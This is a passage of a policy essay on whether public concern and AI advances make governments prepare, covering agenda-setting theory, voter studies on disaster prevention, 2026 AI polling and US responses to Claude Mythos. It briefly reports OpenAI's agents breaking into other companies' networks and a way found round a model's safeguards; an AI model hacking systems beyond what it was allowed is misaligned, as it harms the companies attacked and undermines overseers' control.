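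If Waymo's cars are safer overall than human drivers on freeways, the ban will also lead to injuries among some passengers who now travel with human drivers instead. The DMV gave more weight to the safety of construction workers, who never agreed to take part in the experiment. Its choice is defensible, though a regulator that looked only at total injuries might have chosen differently.

California's officials prepared in some ways and waited in others. They had permits and crash reports in place long before the first paying passenger, yet they expanded Waymo's territory in the month its freeway service began. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures taken after May. In 2023 the DMV took all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road, but rules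 it adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a company's operations without suspending all of them. The DMV used those rules within a week of the November incidents, before a Waymo car had hurt anyone in a construction zone.

That speed depended on public evidence and a permit requirement, which regulators of AI models mostly lack. Other drivers could film the cars' mistakes on public roads, and Waymo needed the state's permission to operate. The DMV will lift the bar only when Waymo has shown that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' networks, outsiders had no video to watch, and no agency had issued a permit that it could suspend.

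## Whether public concern makes governments prepare

When California barred Waymo from its freeways, officials had a video that millions of people had watched. Public attention may have sped up the decision, though nobody has shown that it did. Optimistic writers expect something similar with AI in general. They think people will see what it can do, become worried and press their governments to prepare. That will work only if voters care enough about AI to act, and if they reward politicians for preventing harm as well as for helping afterwards.

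### How a problem gets onto the agenda

Political scientists have long asked why governments take up some problems and neglect others that are just as serious. John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent "streams": the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have ready, and politics, which includes the public mood and changes of government. Occasionally a crisis or an election opens a *policy window*, a short period in which a determined advocate can present a proposal as the solution to a problem and get it passed.

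If Kingdon's account is right, an AI law could pass without a disaster, because an election can also open a policy window. The law would consist mostly of proposals that advocates already had, just as supporters of an Iraq war were already arguing for one when the attacks of 2001 gave them their chance. The weakness of the account is that windows are much easier to identify afterwards, because on this account any law that passes must have had one.

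Anthony Downs, an economist, was gloomier about how long people stay interested. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) he described an *issue-attention cycle* with five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem but the public does not.
2. Some event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved.
3. People realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
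4. Interest declines.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the cycle began.

Downs expected this cycle with problems that hurt only a minority, that come from arrangements benefiting many people or a powerful few, and that soon stop being exciting. AI so far fits the first two conditions fairly well, but it fits the third badly because developers keep releasing startling new models, each of which could restart the cycle. Downs also noticed that agencies created at the height of public interest usually outlast it. The US Environmental Protection Agency, created in 1970, still exists. If he was right, a government should use a period of alarm about AI to set up permanent bodies with staff and legal powers.

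Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied *focusing events*, sudden events that push a problem up the political agenda. He limited the term to events that are fairly rare, that do harm or could do more, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He found that their effect depended heavily on who was organised to use them. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to press Congress for safety measures, but no comparable group did this with hurricanes, which led mostly to talk about relief. Congress had failed to agree on an oil pollution law for well over a decade, but passed one within about 17 months of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989.

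OpenAI's break-ins of 2026 only partly fit Birkland's definition. They were sudden and rare, but the public and policymakers learned of some of them only months later. A gradual loss of jobs would hardly fit. A large AI-assisted attack on a power grid would fit well, and by Birkland's account, strong measures against the next such attack would follow if an organised group were ready to demand them. None of the three writers thought rising concern was enough by itself.

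### What voters rewarded

Even a concerned public may reward governments for the wrong thing. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every county. For the three years before each election, they calculated each county's total disaster damage and total federal disaster spending. They counted spending on compensation and repairs as relief, and spending on such things as flood defences and hurricane planning as preparedness.

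They then estimated an equation of roughly this form:

*V* = *b*₁ × damage + *b*₂ × relief + *b*₃ × preparedness + *b*₄ × previous *V* + county effect + year effect,

where *V* is the percentage of the county's vote that went to the president's party. Damage and spending enter as logarithms of dollars per person. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. What remains is whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when the government had spent more than usual there.

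Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yet preparedness spending seemed to be an excellent investment. A 1% increase, about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less damage over the next election cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar saved about $15 once later years were included, assuming a 4% interest rate and defences that lose 6% of their value annually. The government nevertheless spent $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

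A president could therefore expect about 37 votes from spending $1 million on relief and none from spending it on preparedness, even though the preparedness would prevent about $15 million of damage.

The often-repeated $15 figure is uncertain. The study's margin of error runs from about $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone. The figure is also an average, and governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less. The voting results are correlations, since relief was not assigned to counties at random, and presidents sent more of it to counties that already supported them. Healy and Malhotra controlled for each county's previous vote, and their result held up in several other checks, but something they did not measure could still have both brought a county relief and moved its voters towards the president.

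Voters rewarded relief spending only when the money went directly to individuals. Spending on debris removal, which helps everyone in a town, won no votes. This is discouraging for AI policy because nearly everything a government can do to prepare, from testing models to hiring inspectors, also benefits the public as a whole. Only 0.4% of the preparedness money went to individuals, so the study could not show whether voters would have rewarded preparedness spending if more of it had gone to them directly.

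Alarm did help for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Californians voted for $4.1 billion of flood defences, although experts had been warning about the state's levees before the storm. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection the top concern. The two questions differed, so the real fall may have been smaller, but Downs would have predicted a decline.

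If voters treat AI as they treated floods, better information about AI will not be enough to make governments prepare. A voter may know exactly how dangerous a model is and still give a minister no credit for the testing laboratory that found the danger, because nothing visible happened. The minister would win more votes by waiting for an attack and then compensating the victims.

### Do voters really dislike prevention?

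Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that political scientists have drawn the wrong lesson from those elections. In 2021 they asked 2,932 American adults whether the government should give priority to preventing disasters or to relief. 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief, and a majority of those who distrusted the government also chose prevention. A smaller survey in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

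They also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

Hypothetical votes have no consequences, so the researchers also looked at real ones. They found 11 state referendums since 1990 that were proposed by legislatures and dealt only with disaster prevention. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislature-proposed referendums on all subjects. With only 11 cases, the difference means little, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. Still, voters generally didn't reject prevention when asked about it directly.

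Both studies can be right, because the survey told people what the governor had spent, whereas few real voters know what their county received for flood planning. Voters are more likely to notice relief, since it follows an event already in the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, so legislators may not advertise the prevention they pay for. Healy and Malhotra found a hint that publicity helps. In the late 1990s the federal government ran a prominent programme, Project Impact, that gave communities grants to prepare for disasters. The president's party gained 1.9 points more in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

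This finding is more hopeful for AI, but politicians would have to tell voters about preparations that are technical and partly secret, and voters would have to remember them on election day.

### What people say about AI

Most Americans in both parties want more regulation of AI. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little, including 53% of Republicans. In May, 77% of registered voters called federal regulation urgent, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

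Concern about AI varies a good deal between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of adults in 25 countries, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The median was 34%. That year, 70% of people surveyed in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG thought AI needed regulation. In Britain, 72% told the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

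Comparing South Korea with the United States gives no support to the idea that governments act in proportion to how worried their citizens are about AI. South Korea is among the least worried countries but has had a broad AI law in force since January 2026, while the United States is among the most worried and has no federal equivalent. Two countries are weak evidence, however, and South Korea's law is partly meant to promote its industry.

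Support for slowing AI down is much harder to measure than support for regulation, because it depends on the alternative. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The polling firm Data for Progress described the bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68% of them, and 63% of the Republicans, supported it (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*).

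Other polls that summer and autumn gave quite different figures. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes one conducted for Politico. For *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between several pairs of options.

| Poll (2026) | What people chose or supported | Share | Share for the alternative |
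|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September | A pause until rules exist, and a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% opposed |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban, if the only alternative is no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Slowing AI development would be good | 55% | 13% said bad |
| Politico, September | Pausing development to reduce the risks | 48% | 31% said continue |
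| AI Policy Institute, June | A ban on more powerful systems, if the alternative is required safety standards | 21% | 66% |

Support for some kind of ban or pause ranges from 21% to 68%, and the lowest and highest results came only about three months apart. Opinion did not change that much over one summer. Most people seem to want somebody to control AI, and will accept a ban if a poll offers no milder form of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A politician who took the 68% as a mandate for the Sanders bill might lose much of that support once an opponent proposed mandatory safety tests instead.

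### How much it matters to them

People can have an opinion about AI without voting on it. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without suggesting any answers, and about 1% have named AI. Pew's early 2025 survey on 24 national problems did not include AI. Polls that ask directly about AI therefore make it look more pressing than it is to most voters, who also have to think about prices, health care and immigration.

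Worry about AI and demand for action don't always go together. The AP-NORC poll of October 2026 found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60 about how fast AI is developing (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). But in the Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those over 65.

Polls from 2026 do not clearly show a steady rise in alarm about AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in March that 57% of people thought AI was moving too fast, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. But 15% of the March respondents chose "not sure", and 67% of those who gave an opinion said too fast, so there may have been no rise. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who said AI harms society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, after several AI researchers had publicly warned of human extinction and 69% of the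 public had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. A three-point change in a poll of 1,277 people could easily be chance.

Many voters were also cautious about AI before the events of 2026. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to a race with countries like China. University of Maryland surveys found that support for two rules on deepfakes had changed by only a few percentage points since 2024. When more than 80% of people already favour a rule, new advances in AI can add few supporters.

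Experiments are better evidence of whether news changes minds, because researchers decide at random who sees it. In 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave about 2,400 American adults short texts about when AI would transform work, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. The early dates did little to change people's support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. These policies concern jobs rather than rules for dangerous models, and one short text is much weaker than months of headlines. Still, the result suggests that campaigners may not win people over with short timelines alone.

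Press coverage can be more useful to officials as a signal than as a means of persuasion. Xavier cites a finding by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that media reports of AI incidents are an incomplete measure of harm but can give early warning of issues that will shape public debate. Coverage had grown for deepfakes, child safety, fraud and cyberattacks, and disruption to jobs. But counts of these reports leave out accidents that companies keep secret, and they depend on the share of incidents that journalists hear about and choose to cover. If that share rises from 5% to 10%, the number of reports doubles even if the number of incidents stays the same.

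### Jobs, electricity and children

Many people worry most about harms that could affect their own lives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people what effect they expected AI to have in 13 areas. Overall expectations were positive only for medical research. They were worst for privacy, where 69% expected harm and 6% a benefit, followed by children's safety online and jobs. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, a survey for the think tank Third Way, also found voters most worried about immediate risks to themselves and their families. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, seven in ten people said AI would reduce the number of jobs.

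The public is almost as concerned about catastrophe as about children's safety and jobs, and on some questions equally concerned. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost the same share said so about protecting workers. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought this almost certain. It seems unlikely that one person in six really expects extinction while still saving for retirement, so some of these answers probably express dislike of AI more than a forecast. Worries about children's safety and jobs may carry more weight when people vote, because these problems, unlike extinction, already affect families directly.

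The clearest case of public concern leading to binding limits is data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. People who live near them complain about noise, water use and electricity bills. In the spring of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area. Its *AI W38 Topline* shows that in a later survey, opposition rose from 58% to 70% among adults under 30 and from 41% to 57% among those 65 and over. Towns passed moratoriums, and in June voters in Monterey Park, California, approved what the Miami Herald describes as probably the first permanent city ban by ballot initiative.

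States were more cautious. In March about a dozen were considering construction bans, but a firm that tracks legislation told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the bills making progress were generally modest. Local opponents had advantages that people who fear a rogue model lack: a specific building to oppose, neighbours who would all be affected, and a council with the power to refuse permission.

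Restricting data centres could slow AI somewhat by making computing power scarcer, but it would not target dangerous models in particular, and companies can build elsewhere. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that fear of AI and opposition to data centres are distinct. If so, a government could satisfy opponents of data centres with a law on electricity prices without addressing the fear of AI.

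### Congress and the midterms

By mid-2026, about 7% of Congress (40 current members) had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, according to a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. If the handful was five, the number has doubled roughly every 13 months, while the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled much faster. The LessWrong count of about 20 members who took AGI seriously used a stricter test, since a member can mention loss of control in order to dismiss it.

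Discussion increased as public concern grew, but models also improved, lobbying increased, and the companies themselves issued more warnings. The counts don't show which of these led members to discuss AI more.

Public support has not made politicians willing to follow Sanders. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence outright. Less than two weeks earlier, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) had described likely Democratic presidential candidates avoiding his call for a pause. They may be underestimating public support, as the state legislators did with disaster prevention, or they may be right that few people would vote on the issue. Most Democrats asked about his earlier proposal for a data-centre moratorium in late 2025 rejected it, but by the following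 August candidates across the political spectrum were calling for pauses in their states.

The Democrats did well in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and will control Congress from January. AI was an issue in the campaign. Data centres featured in major races, and 67% of adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. The industry also funded both sides of the argument over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and OpenAI's president, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation.

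None of this shows that AI changed the result. The president's party has lost seats in the House of Representatives in all but two midterms since the Second World War, a pattern that began long before chatbots. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party was better at handling AI, which gave worried voters little reason to switch. People who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI may have disapproved of him in general. A researcher could use Healy and Malhotra's method to check whether Republicans lost more ground than usual in counties where a company had proposed a data centre. But this would measure anger about data centres, so it would be weak evidence about fear of dangerous models.

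The election may matter for AI policy whether or not AI influenced it. Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* reports that Democrats plan bills on electricity costs, companies' liability for harm, and independent safety assessments of advanced models. Kingdon described this kind of window, in which a change of power gives existing proposals a chance without a disaster. Three days after the vote, Trump said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". He can veto the bills, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

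## What governments did after AlphaGo, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude Mythos

Hardly any government could have missed four AI advances: AlphaGo in 2016, ChatGPT in 2022, DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and, most recently, Claude Mythos. Trump's Treasury secretary called the heads of several of America's largest banks to an urgent meeting about Claude Mythos, seven months before Trump declared himself wholly in favour of "Super Intelligence". Governments responded to all four advances, but a quick response isn't necessarily useful. They may prepare for a harm, promote their own AI industry or try to beat a rival.

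### AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced about 1 trillion won ($860 million) for AI research. In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that alarmed Americans and helped start the space race.

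The dates only loosely support the idea that AlphaGo prompted China's 2017 AI plan. China had already listed AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, and parts of the 2017 plan resemble a strategy that the White House published in October 2016. AlphaGo may have made the Chinese plan more ambitious, but nobody can show that the plan depended on it. Both countries were mainly promoting their industries, which was reasonable because a Go-playing program posed no threat. The Chinese plan also promised initial AI laws and safety assessments by 2025.

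After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, governments prepared, though slowly. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot for about four weeks from the end of March 2023. In April, Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models, which became its AI institute that November. The same month, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Two days before the summit, and eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Joe Biden signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required companies that trained the largest models to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending these requirements after less than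 15 months, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*.

When ChatGPT came out, the European Union was already negotiating its AI Act, and national governments had begun drafting clauses on general-purpose models. ChatGPT made those rules much more urgent. In the last weeks of the talks, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups, but negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models in December 2023. China's binding rules for public chatbots took effect sooner, in August 2023, though they deal with political content as well as safety.

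In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and whose performance was close to that of the best American ones. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Within weeks Italy had blocked the DeepSeek app, and Australia and Taiwan had banned it from government devices, mainly over worries about data.

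Researchers at Cisco reported that R1 refused none of 50 harmful test requests. This finding had little visible effect on policy, though it should have worried governments more than where the app stored its data, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. DeepSeek probably didn't cause that either, since Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order and commissioned the strategy three days after R1's release, before many politicians had heard of the model.

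### The alarm over Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to put the model on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in video software, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

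Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to 11 large partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software before anyone else had a similar model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed with the company that the software industry needed time to prepare.

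On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and other large banks. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about Mythos and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Powell's presence suggested regulators saw a danger to the whole financial system. The public learned of the meeting two days later from reports such as Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026).

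Other countries followed within days or weeks. The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders that Friday, the Bank of England planned a meeting with bank and insurance executives, and Indian officials held emergency meetings.

Public visibility explains only part of this speed. Anthropic had been talking to American officials before the announcement, so the officials probably arranged the bank meeting because of what they had learned in private. Many of the bankers were also already in Washington for an industry event. Anthropic could also have said nothing, and although coding scores had made such a model foreseeable, only the company could tell governments that it existed.

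It isn't clear who decided to hold the model back. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke on television of Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had figured everything out. Anthropic presented the restriction as its own choice. Relations between the government and the company were already bad, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Another part of the government was nevertheless passing on the company's warning.

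### The order that shrank

Some officials wanted an agency that would review AI models as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. By 21 May the White House had an executive order ready to sign and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes how Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against it overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump called off the ceremony and said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

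Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump "quietly signed" a revised version (The Washington Times, 2026). Under the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine models with advanced hacking abilities before giving them to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. Some in the industry had wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Both versions were voluntary, and both stated that they did not authorize compulsory licensing.

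Mythos illustrates what the government lost by shortening the period. Several of Anthropic's partners had used the model for weeks before its announcement in April. If the new arrangement had existed then and Anthropic had used it in full, officials could have started testing about 30 days before those partners, and perhaps two months before the public heard of the model. The May draft could have given them up to two months more. That estimate is generous, because a developer can't hand over a model it hasn't finished training, and a company that doesn't want to wait can decline to take part.

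The order also reflects the danger that officials had just seen. It directs agencies to repair their systems and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and it directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes in which someone uses AI to break into computers. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" only if it is good enough at hacking, so one that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

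Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong, and within two weeks events had given some support to both views. Senator Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that the review would stay voluntary and thought officials could use it to gain control over much else.

### Two models switched off

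On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, meant to speed up the use of AI in military and intelligence work. It ordered the overdue update to the rules on autonomous weapons and required national security agencies to make sure that no company could switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system that American forces rely on. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called it a "study in conflicting impulses" because the government wanted as much commercial AI as possible but feared the limits that companies might build into it. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Toh and describes what happened a week later.

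By then Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, on general sale. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for all customers.

The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the concern had reached the White House through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that rival models on the market posed the same risks. It said the weakness did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

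The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which governments normally use to keep goods and technology from foreign buyers. It did not use the review that Trump had set up ten days earlier, which agencies were still designing. The United States suddenly cut allied governments off from a tool that many were using to find flaws in their own critical systems. The memorandum of 5 June had said that no company must ever be able to do this to American forces. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

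Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the shutdown on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and that customers got Fable 5 back the next day. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and work more closely with the government, but Axios could not establish what had changed, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

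The American government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In June 2026, the government thus restricted access to leading models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, although it had no law written for the purpose and had just promised not to require licences.

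### Whether agencies met the deadlines

The order of 2 June gave agencies 30 days for some tasks and 60 for others. Outsiders have no way to check several of these tasks. For example, agencies that run national security systems had 30 days to "prioritize" cyber defence, which could mean anything from a new budget to a memo. Three other tasks were supposed to produce something outsiders could look for.

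The Department of Homeland Security had until 2 July to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian networks. CISA's three-day deadline for dealing with serious flaws, also from June, seems to fit that instruction.

The clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, was due on the same day but opened 12 days late, on 14 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Administration launched Gold Eagle Initiative*). The Treasury runs it with other agencies and private companies. It uses models such as Mythos to find flaws, then tries to get the worst ones repaired first. The White House (2026) hoped it would also stop different teams from scanning the same software. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the clearinghouse was already receiving reports when it opened, and an official said the number of flaws people were finding had risen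 sharply.

Gold Eagle is the clearest example of American preparation after Mythos, but it started late and with weak legal and financial support. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that the main legal protections for companies that share such information would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them. According to the website Legis1, the Treasury had not asked for dedicated money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request. Gold Eagle opened 98 days after the April announcement. By then, a Mythos-class model had already been on public sale, with safeguards that the government considered faulty.

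The review of new models was due by 1 August. A White House official said that the government had finished it in time, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The framework is dated 31 July, which supports the official's account. The order classifies the hacking tests, but not the framework. The official said that the government need not "broadcast" a document merely because it is unclassified.

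*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. Companies that were not invited could not find out what they were supposed to agree to. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries in the industry that these companies would stay out of the review for that reason. A voluntary system is weakest where a company refuses to join, and small developers and newcomers are the most likely to be missing.

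Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to justify, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. It is less clear why the confidentiality rules, or the way officials choose trusted partners, should also be secret.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain responded to Mythos mainly by repairing its own systems. Pilot schemes fixed more than 1,000 government vulnerabilities, using frontier models for the kind of work Anthropic had recommended. The governing Labour Party had promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the AI minister's announcement in October 2026, six months after Mythos, still put no obligation on those companies.

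In August 2026, four months after the Mythos announcement, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had set that date in 2024, after negotiations that ChatGPT had made more urgent. A slow response to one advance can be ready in time for a later one, provided that nobody repeals it in between. The United States had also created reporting duties after ChatGPT, but Trump revoked them 15 months before the Mythos announcement. Hendrix points out that those duties could have brought risks like those of Mythos to the government's attention.

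Europe's powers did not give it access to the most capable models on the same terms as Washington. Axios asked whether foreign governments might become trusted partners under the American framework, but the EU declined to comment and Britain didn't answer (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). After June, some European politicians were as worried about losing access to American AI as about what the models could do. A country that builds its own models for this reason may become more secure, but it also adds another developer that needs oversight.

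### Self-policing and a new name

By September the public had far more evidence that AI was dangerous than in April. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' networks, and several industry leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown. But on 22 September Trump told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not "stifle" AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, but that the Justice Department would watch it closely.

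Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that leaders of more than 20 countries had just asked for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China signed. Trump compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to those who warn about climate change. He treated failed predictions as a reason to ignore new ones, which is how the cry-wolf effect is supposed to work. But climate scientists did not make the forecast he mocked, that everyone would be dead within 12 years. The US and Chinese governments were nevertheless discussing a channel for talking about AI dangers before a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping that week.

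On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. He called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Technical checks on what its models can do, including whether they break into other systems.
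2. An internal team that tests whether those checks work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

If the companies carry this out properly, it could do more than the June order in some respects, because it covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking and applies to models still in training. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator and a method that suit it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that the accord creates no new legal duties. Sacks treated the problem as largely solved, while Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

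That same day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents began hacking other systems. A board committee might have made those warnings harder to ignore, but it might have learned of them late because it relies on the company's staff and on an evaluator the company selects.

Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. He said the word "artificial" makes the intelligence "sound fake" (Mint, *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*). Agencies must use the new term in letters, public statements and policy documents (Yeni Şafak, *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*). The president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition (Stanciuc,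 2026, in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In the meantime, "super intelligence" has the existing legal definition of AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

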